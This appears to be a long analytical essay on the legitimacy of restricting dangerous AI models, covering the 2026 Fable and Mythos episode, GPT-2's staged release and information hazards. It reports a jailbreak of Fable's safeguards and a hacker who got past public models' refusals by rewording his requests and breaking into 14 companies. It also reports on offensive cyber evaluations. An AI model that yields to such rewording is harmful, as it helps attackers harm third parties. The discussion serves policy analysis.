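Suppose a small software firm takes on 100 risky jobs a year and wants to avoid damaging anyone's machines. Its staff misjudge 20 of the jobs when they rely on their own judgment and would misjudge 5 if they followed Fenn's rules. Raz thinks they should follow the rules without weighing each job afresh, because their own weighing produces the extra mistakes. A specialist who would misjudge only 2 has no such reason to follow Fenn's rules.

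Raz accepted that authority is patchy in this way, and suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Unutmaz could make a similar claim about immunology. But even a specialist may have reason to follow a rule that works only if everybody follows it, such as an agreement not to publish the router flaws before a set date.

In later work, Raz added that authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition would rule out a developer's authority over how many evenings an adult spends with a companion chatbot, but not its authority over attacks on strangers' routers.

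On Raz's account, there must be evidence about whoever claims authority as well as about the danger. Fenn's rules bind the software firm only if they reduce its mistakes, and the firm can sensibly rely on them only if it has grounds to believe they do. Marlow could be the wiser company and still be of no use to anyone, because nobody could tell that it was wiser. The article *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority makes up for the weakness of other people's judgement, so it is justified only if those people don't run into very similar problems when they adopt a policy of obeying. Someone who can't assess a model may be just as bad at assessing the companies that make them. A record that outsiders have checked would help, since it is easier to compare past warnings with what happened than to test a model.

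Peter reports an objection from Stephen Darwall, who thinks Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. A man whose accountant is always right would be silly to ignore her advice, but he doesn't wrong her by ignoring it, and she may not force him to take it. Raz's account works best as an explanation of why people should heed a developer's warning. Forcing them to heed it seems to need a further justification, such as a danger to other people.

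### Companies that choose their customers

Seth Lazar thinks AI companies govern their users, and he accuses the companies of "patrician power". "Patrician" suggests a small upper class that governs for everybody's benefit and answers to nobody else. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, it decided which defenders would get a head start, and a hospital outside that group had no say.

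*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a similar charge from the political scientist Allison Stanger, who calls a world dominated by frontier models authoritarian in structure, whatever the people running it intend. This is close to Pettit's own view. Stanger proposes a federated system founded by civil society, rather than one left to the industry or to universities it funds.

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, objects mainly to the results of these restrictions. Its paper *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases and export controls concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, while doing little about the weak software that makes attacks possible. It cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction provides only a short delay. It argues that the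 government and the companies should use that time to patch software faster and strengthen infrastructure. Instead, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but worries that less friendly companies could later use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. This is a good argument against making gated access permanent. It doesn't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos in April, since maintainers need a short delay to finish repairs.

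In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) also takes the dangers seriously and doesn't ask for openness at all costs. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete at the frontier, so that a few companies no longer decide who can work there.

Companies can reply that they are free to choose their customers. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended this freedom in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought the Pentagon was entitled to buy elsewhere, but not to threaten the company with ruin for refusing to sell on the government's terms. He also thought no military should let a private company hold a kill switch over technology it relies on.

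Patel's two points are more compatible than they may seem, because a refusal matters more when buyers have no substitute. Pettit gives the example of a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms. The pharmacist owns the medicine but still interferes with the patient's choice. A developer whose model is far better than any other at finding flaws in hospital software is in a similar position.

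Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes a rule between forcing providers to sell and leaving them completely free. Providers could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality of service to hold back competitors while favouring their own applications. They could still turn away a customer who seemed dangerous, but not simply because the customer was a rival.

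Estlund's question applies less easily to companies, because a developer that won't sell a model hasn't commanded anyone, and nobody has a duty to obey Fenn. The question becomes fair when a company's private rules determine what large parts of the public can do. Abiri describes this as public authority that companies hold in practice without public authorisation, and argues that better internal procedures can't substitute for rules the public helped make.

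Consulting the public doesn't give a company the right to decide if the company can ignore the result. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles it trains Claude on. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice, and likens the exercise to market research.

### The order of 12 June 2026

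An elected government seems to have a better answer than any company to "what makes you boss?" The US government tested that answer three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events from sources on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called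 at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. in a letter, which a US official later confirmed came from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

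Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, could do what the report described. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

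The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the weakness and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the weakness. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes officials who had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

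The two accounts could mostly both be true, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, concluded that they could not (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Amodei may have refused because he thought a spoken description was thin evidence, and officials may have thought he was reckless to wait for more. They mainly disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and outsiders couldn't settle that without the report.

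The order also fitted its stated reason poorly. If a model's safeguards can be bypassed, American criminals can bypass them as easily as foreign ones, yet the order named only foreigners. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another concern, that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order focused on foreigners and covered Mythos as well as Fable. But the remedy for that concern is better security at Anthropic and its partners, not a repair to Fable's safeguards. People who don't know which reason led the government to act can't tell whether the order was proportionate or when it should have ended.

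Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter of protest from cybersecurity specialists, dated 14 June. Reports of the number of signatories differ. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 by that Sunday evening, Krikorian gave more than 80 that weekend, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. On 29 June The National was still reporting "at least 100".

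The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, since other models, including Chinese ones, had similar abilities. Defense One (2026) reported that they asked the government to make AI policy through a democratic rule-making process and to enforce it openly, with enough time for companies to fix problems. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who signed the letter, had read Amazon's findings and thought the government's response was disproportionate. She was not wholly independent, because Anthropic had given her the findings, but few other people outside the dispute had seen them.

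The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, numbering over 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier, which it said stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

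Anthropic also published results that make the order look unnecessary. It reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the marginal risk from that demonstration was close to zero. Anthropic added that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic was judging its own product and reporting the centre's opinion second-hand, and its tests wouldn't resolve a concern about China.

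The agreement also doesn't show that the government had persuaded the company. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models whenever it liked. Someone familiar with the dispute told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now dare to cross the White House. Pettit would recognise this pattern, in which people who live under a power they can't contest learn to please whoever holds it, and the power rarely has to be used again.

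### GPT‑5.6 and the missing criteria

The White House turned next to OpenAI. In late June, at the government's request, the company released GPT‑5.6 only as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at first about twenty companies. eablair1's *An Americanized Caste System* quotes an internal memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default, but went along with it as the best route to a wider release, which came in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

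The preview was much milder than the June order. Nobody lost a model they had been using, and the wait was short. OpenAI had formally agreed to it, but the request was probably harder to refuse two weeks after the same government had shut down a rival's product.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, complained to The National that the public didn't know how the government was choosing, and asked, "What factors are they using?" FIRE regards developing and using AI as expression protected by the First Amendment. This view is easier to accept for a model that answers questions than for one that breaks into computers, but Coleman's complaint about the criteria doesn't depend on it. A company that the government had left out could not argue that it met the standard, because it didn't know the standard.

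### An elected government and an unelected company

The government still has advantages no developer can match. Voters can remove it, and Congress can change the powers it uses. It can bind every American developer at once, so the most optimistic one can't release a dangerous model while the others hold back. It also answers, at least formally, to people a model might harm who aren't the developer's customers and so can't pressure the company by taking their business elsewhere.

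But winning an election doesn't make everything officials do afterwards legitimate. On Estlund's account, a decision binds people because it comes from a procedure they can recognise as tending to get things right. The procedure in June consisted of a report from one company, a private check by an intelligence agency and a day of telephone calls. The agency's check may have been excellent, but voters had no way of knowing, and they can hardly hold officials to account for a judgement whose grounds they haven't seen.

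The people named in the order had even less say, because they are foreigners and can't vote in American elections. The French staff of a hospital in Lyon, for example, have no more of a vote over the Commerce Department than over Anthropic.

Urgency excuses some of this. Mill's official may seize the man at the unsafe bridge without stopping to explain, and a government that believes a model is about to help attackers may reasonably switch it off before explaining why. But the official can explain as soon as the man is safe. Krikorian demanded a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The government could have met most of these demands within days without describing the weakness.

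Raz's test gives a less certain result. Hospitals and software makers already had strong reasons to prevent attacks, so the order's authority over them was justified if obeying it prevented more attacks than they would have prevented with the models. Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not, but the National Security Agency may have known something that would change the answer. On the public evidence, defenders had little reason to believe that the order served them.

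Anthropic therefore had the better case on the evidence in June, although it had hidden a restriction of its own from customers earlier that same week. The government had the better claim to make the decision. Its failing was also much easier to correct, since it could publish its criteria and reasons next time, whereas publishing evidence would not make Anthropic an elected body. That favours giving the final decision to a public body, as long as the law requires it to explain its decisions and lets people challenge them. Without those conditions, an unexplained government order is worse in one respect than a company's refusal, because the developer can't turn to another government the way a customer can turn to another developer.

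Anthropic asks for roughly this arrangement. In its statement on the night of the order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises. Under these principles, the government could block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, but only through a defined administrative process. Hot Air suspects that the auditors in such a system would be Anthropic's friends. That suspicion is a reason to write rules about who may audit, and Anthropic shouldn't write them.

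## Whether past warnings about dangerous models were borne out

Companies and governments usually have to decide whether to restrict a model before it has hurt anyone, so people asked to accept the decision have to rely partly on how earlier warnings turned out. Two of those warnings have a long enough public record to examine. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator, GPT‑2, for fear that people would use it to deceive others. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

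A warning justifies restricting a model only if the model would add something to what criminals can already do. Checking a warning therefore means asking whether the model increased the harm, as well as whether the predicted misuse happened. Suppose a company correctly predicts that criminals will write scam emails with its model. If they send no more emails and fool no more people than before, the model has done no damage.

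### What a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea, marginal risk, into a test for models with open weights. They compare such models with closed ones, or with older technology such as web search, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens already.
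3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the model adds, given those risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Fenn's result of 31 routers out of 40 covers only part of the fourth step. If an amateur with free software can break into 28 of those 31, the model adds three routers and perhaps some speed, whereas it adds all 31 if the amateur can't break into any.

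Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded only that those six couldn't show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two examples. They found that open models posed considerable marginal risk in the case of fake sexual images, because someone could retrain a model to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could then use it, and such images had already harmed people. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had had tools for this for years and defenders could use the new models too. But they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two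 years later, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview threatened that balance.

The test can't settle a release decision alone, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Marginal risk also changes with time. A model that adds a lot of risk in April may add very little by October, when rivals have caught up, so a developer that restricts a model on these grounds needs to keep measuring the risk.

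### GPT‑2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT‑2 as a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists the misuses the company feared: fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters, or weights, in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that this staged release set off a debate, though some researchers still recommend the method.

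The evidence in February consisted of sample texts and scores on standard language tests. Readers could see that GPT‑2 wrote better than earlier programs, but OpenAI hadn't shown that people would believe the model's output or that spammers would gain anything by using it. The company called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had replicated GPT‑2 and would publish his version, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size as the full GPT‑2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. This was a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because Leahy's restraint made little difference once somebody else disagreed with him. Withholding GPT‑2 therefore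 mainly hindered amateurs, since a government running a propaganda campaign could easily have paid $50,000 to train its own model.

OpenAI published much better evidence in November, along with the full model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT‑2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only 0.19 points more than the version OpenAI had released in August. The version from May scored 6.07. OpenAI had also looked for misuse and found minimal evidence of it. It had seen people discuss using GPT‑2 for spam and phishing, but no working examples. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector missed about 5 per cent of the full model's output.

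OpenAI therefore gave the public its best evidence about the danger when it no longer had a restriction to justify. This was partly unavoidable because the research took time. But the ratings for the smaller versions would have been just as useful in May to someone judging whether the delay made sense.

OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse, because a scam email that works usually looks as though a person wrote it. The lack of observed misuse is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI was wrong to worry. Suppose someone had put the chance of serious misuse at 20 per cent and thought OpenAI would notice it half the time. Of 100 such models, 20 would be misused, and OpenAI would miss 10 of those cases. It would also find no misuse of the 80 harmless models. Of the 90 models with no observed misuse, 10 would have been misused, so she should lower her estimate from 20 per cent to about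 11 per cent. If she thought OpenAI would notice 95 per cent of cases, her estimate should fall to about 1 per cent.

The delay may also have prevented some harm by giving people time to build detectors and get used to machine-written text. OpenAI had to decide with what it knew in February, so a lack of harm later would not make the restriction a mistake. The restriction also limited users fairly little, since anyone could use a smaller version of GPT‑2 in the meantime.

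The full GPT-2 model has been public since November 2019, and no one has traced a wave of deception to its release. This is better evidence than the nine months of monitoring before the full release, because the restriction can no longer explain the lack of such a wave. The most reasonable conclusion is that OpenAI took a defensible precaution on thin evidence, and that this model turned out to pose little of the danger OpenAI feared.

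Image generators turned out to be more harmful than GPT‑2. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion by letting people use the model on the company's machines, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Kapoor and colleagues describe the harm people have since done with open image models as clear and demonstrated. Anyone who had concluded from GPT‑2 that warnings about dangerous models are always exaggerated would have been badly wrong about image models three years later.

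### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the limited release of Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 organisations with access included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

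*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes one impressive example, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. OpenBSD's developers had fixed it by the time Anthropic described it, but 99 per cent of the flaws had not been fixed, and Anthropic hadn't said how many it had validated.

There was good reason to withhold the details. By convention, people who find a software flaw keep it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update. Outsiders had to wait for the details to check a finding, unless it could be proved by technical means without revealing it.

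Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a fuller account on 22 May. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be genuine, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be high or critical. The model had therefore raised 165 false alarms in this group and overrated the severity of another 493 real flaws.

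If the remaining findings resemble the ones the firms reviewed, the total is nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, which would make "thousands" a fair estimate. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but outsiders could not check that figure.

Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives 1,596 reports and 97 patches for flaws of every severity. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90-day window, that it was probably undercounting patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

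The later numbers only partly support the explanation about the window, because the overload has lasted longer than the 90 days. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that maintainers already knew about in May, about 60 per cent of those 1,596 flaws would have remained unpatched more than five months later.

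The best evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from Firefox. According to the May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The flaws were probably real, since Mozilla chose to fix them. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model, because Mozilla may also have spent more time or computing on the second search. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

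The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model could carry out an attack in addition to finding flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results. The main test is a 32-step simulated break-in at a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of expert-level security puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

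The simulated network had known weaknesses, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports a narrower warning than many headlines gave, though plenty of hospitals and town councils run poorly defended systems.

### How much Mythos Preview added

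OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to the public in the same month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT‑5.5 also completed the simulated break-in in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to separate the models reliably, since a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

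On this test, the first version of Mythos Preview showed no advantage over GPT‑5.5, which anyone could pay to use. But an attacker using GPT‑5.5 would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to make a model like Mythos Preview safe to release. AISI's scores don't compare Mythos Preview without safeguards to GPT‑5.5 with them, which would be the fair comparison.

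Safeguards on public models had not been stopping much misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) recounts how a hacker in Addis Ababa used two older public models, Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He claimed that he had permission to test their security. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded his request and carried on. He wasn't especially skilled, and had edited his CV on the same hacked server he used for his attacks.

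The case is evidence that Mythos Preview adds less risk of ordinary crime, because people could already commit much of it with public models. It doesn't show that he could have found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

Experts also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap beyond the existing trend. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, argued that it was roughly on trend. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87 per cent in a year, and Mythos Preview scored 93. AISI, however, found that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 had both substantially exceeded the trend on its security tasks. Both could be right, since a model can advance faster at breaking into software than at writing it. Even a model that is on trend can be dangerous if the length of the tasks that models can do doubles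 every few months.

### What the critics got right

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the most useful criticisms, because they could be checked against later evidence. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also thought Anthropic was stopping experts from validating its claims by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, while presenting the refusal as a public service. Henry Ajder, an adviser on AI quoted in the same article, disagreed and thought the claims were substantial.

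Her point about false positives was correct in April. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* complained that the claim of "thousands" of flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. The reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of those cases, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that this figure is little evidence of how often the model raises false alarms before anyone filters its output. Similar models have found nearly every real bug but also reported plausible, nonexistent ones in correct code.

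In May, Anthropic went a long way towards showing whether its security findings were genuine when it reported that 9.4 per cent of those reviewed were false alarms. By November it claimed a better record, with 94.2 per cent genuine. In October it launched a scanner that let maintainers request its findings and sort through them themselves. The share of genuine findings was much lower for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Even if all nine prove genuine, fewer than half of the 34 will have been real flaws.

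One project can't overturn a rate based on more than a thousand reviews, and curl may be unusual because people have already searched it thoroughly. But the questions raised by Khlaaf and on Schneier's site were about unfiltered findings like curl's, and the results in this one public example were poor.

Her request for a comparison with older tools has gone largely unanswered. The May update compares Mythos Preview with other AI models and, in the case of the internet company Cloudflare, with human testers. It doesn't compare the model with the automated scanners that security teams were already using, a comparison that the second and fourth steps of Kapoor's test would require.

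AISI's tests, published soon after the launch, made her point about independent evaluation partly out of date. But AISI tested the model on simulations, and didn't check the flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software.

The charge that these warnings were marketing is harder to assess. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile account, says that the 244-page system card contains no count of newly discovered flaws, and that the claim of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's announcements. If so, Anthropic made its boldest numerical claim in announcements, which required less explanation than the system card.

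The announcement certainly helped Anthropic, but Mozilla's repairs and AISI's tests are good evidence that the model was unusually capable. The claim on Schneier's site that there was no difference was too confident, at least after AISI had tested the newer version.

Anthropic's own timetable gives a better reason for suspicion. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project and said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public seven days later. Anthropic had said that it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it may have been able to release Fable so soon because it settled for broad, imprecise classifiers. Even so, a reader of the 2 June statement would have expected a much longer wait.

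VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes the criticism furthest. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in the year. Attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck also found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with the 629 patches Anthropic reports on a separate dashboard. Anthropic would help its case by explaining the difference.

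The low number of attacks is weaker evidence than VulnCheck suggests. Anthropic was reporting the flaws privately and keeping the model from most attackers, so one would expect few attacks if the restriction worked, but also if the flaws were trivial. The duplicates may be more informative. Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates by November, compared with two in September, and VulnCheck thinks other people had found many of these flaws first. If so, the model found fewer new flaws than its total suggests.

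Critics could argue about Mythos Preview in this much detail because Anthropic kept publishing numbers. OpenAI restricted GPT‑Rosalind, its model for life-science research, in the same month and gave the public little explanation. OpenAI drew far less criticism, but it had published no count of dangerous results for anyone to recheck and no forecast that could turn out wrong. GPT‑Rosalind may have been the more dangerous of the two models, or its restriction may have been unnecessary. Companies can therefore avoid embarrassment by explaining little. Critics could correct this poor incentive by treating silence as a worse fault than an estimate that needs revising.

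### How much time a restriction buys

The defenders' head start ends when a similar model is released with open weights, if not sooner. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from matching models with similar scores and comparing their release dates. GLM‑5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives the gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November, which gives a gap of seven months. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such simulations. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the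 jump that Mythos Preview made.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between early August and early November 2026. An early sign came in July, when AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined Kimi K3. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by the end of that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Four public closed models had done it by then.

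Kimi K3 was still far behind on harder work. On a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models succeeded on 20 on average. How long the restriction on Mythos Preview lasted in practice therefore depended on the attacker. A criminal who wanted to break into a badly run office network had an alternative within months or weeks, but one who wanted to take over an up-to-date browser probably had to wait longer.

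Uren concludes from the progress of open models that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. He is right that restriction can't last, but securing systems takes time, and even a four-month delay would be valuable if people used it well.

Anthropic was using the restriction to find flaws far faster than volunteer open-source maintainers could repair them. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three a day over that period, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. These figures overstate the danger, since some reports will turn out to be false and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first.

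Companies that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws by the end of the project's first month or soon after. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale. For these organisations, having staff who could change the code mattered at least as much as having the best model. A developer that wants its restriction to protect people should therefore fund repairs as well as searches. By May, Anthropic had begun to support one such effort through the Open Source Security Foundation.

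The table separates Anthropic's claims, because they fared differently.

| Claim | Evidence disclosed | Outside check | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2 could spread fake news, impersonation and abuse (February 2019) | Sample texts and test scores; credibility ratings and results of misuse monitoring in November | Two graduates published a model of the same size; Cornell researchers ran the ratings | OpenAI found minimal misuse, and the full model added little to the version already public |
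| Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws (April 2026) | A few examples and 198 manual reviews | Mostly independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by May and confirmed 1,094 as serious | The estimate looks fair for open-source software, but maintainers had patched only 629 of 5,087 reported flaws by November |
| Mythos Preview could exploit flaws better than nearly all humans (April 2026) | Anthropic's own tests and examples | AISI saw it complete 3 of 10 simulated attacks, and a newer version 6 of 10 | Strong against weak defences, untested against good ones; GPT‑5.5 equalled the first score |
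| Many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (June 2026) | A forecast from past progress | AISI and CAISI tested rival models | Four public closed models had completed the same simulated attack by July; Kimi K3 did so once but trailed well behind on harder tasks |
| GPT‑Rosalind needed restricting (April 2026) | Little | Nothing specific enough to check | Nobody can judge from the public record |

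## Whether the evidence can be shown without spreading the danger

OpenAI may have had a good reason for explaining so little about GPT‑Rosalind. The most convincing proof that a model can design a dangerous virus is the design itself, and publishing it would also give it to attackers. Fenn has a milder version of the same problem. Publishing the exact commands its model used on the 31 routers would let any doubter repeat the test, but it would also let thieves use those commands.

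### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what people learn. In a data hazard, the details themselves are dangerous, such as a virus's genetic sequence or the blueprint for a bomb. In an idea hazard, just knowing that something can be done may lead a capable person to work on it, even without the details. An attention hazard can arise when somebody points out which piece of information matters, even if that information is already public. Fenn's commands are a data hazard. Its announcement that a model can break into routers unaided is an idea hazard, and naming the weakest brand would be an attention hazard. Marlow's rivals can infer even from its two sentences that it has built something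 worth hiding.

Bostrom's list of information hazards also includes a firm's risk of losing trade secrets to a competitor. A developer can therefore truthfully call its test results an information hazard when the main risk is to its own profits.

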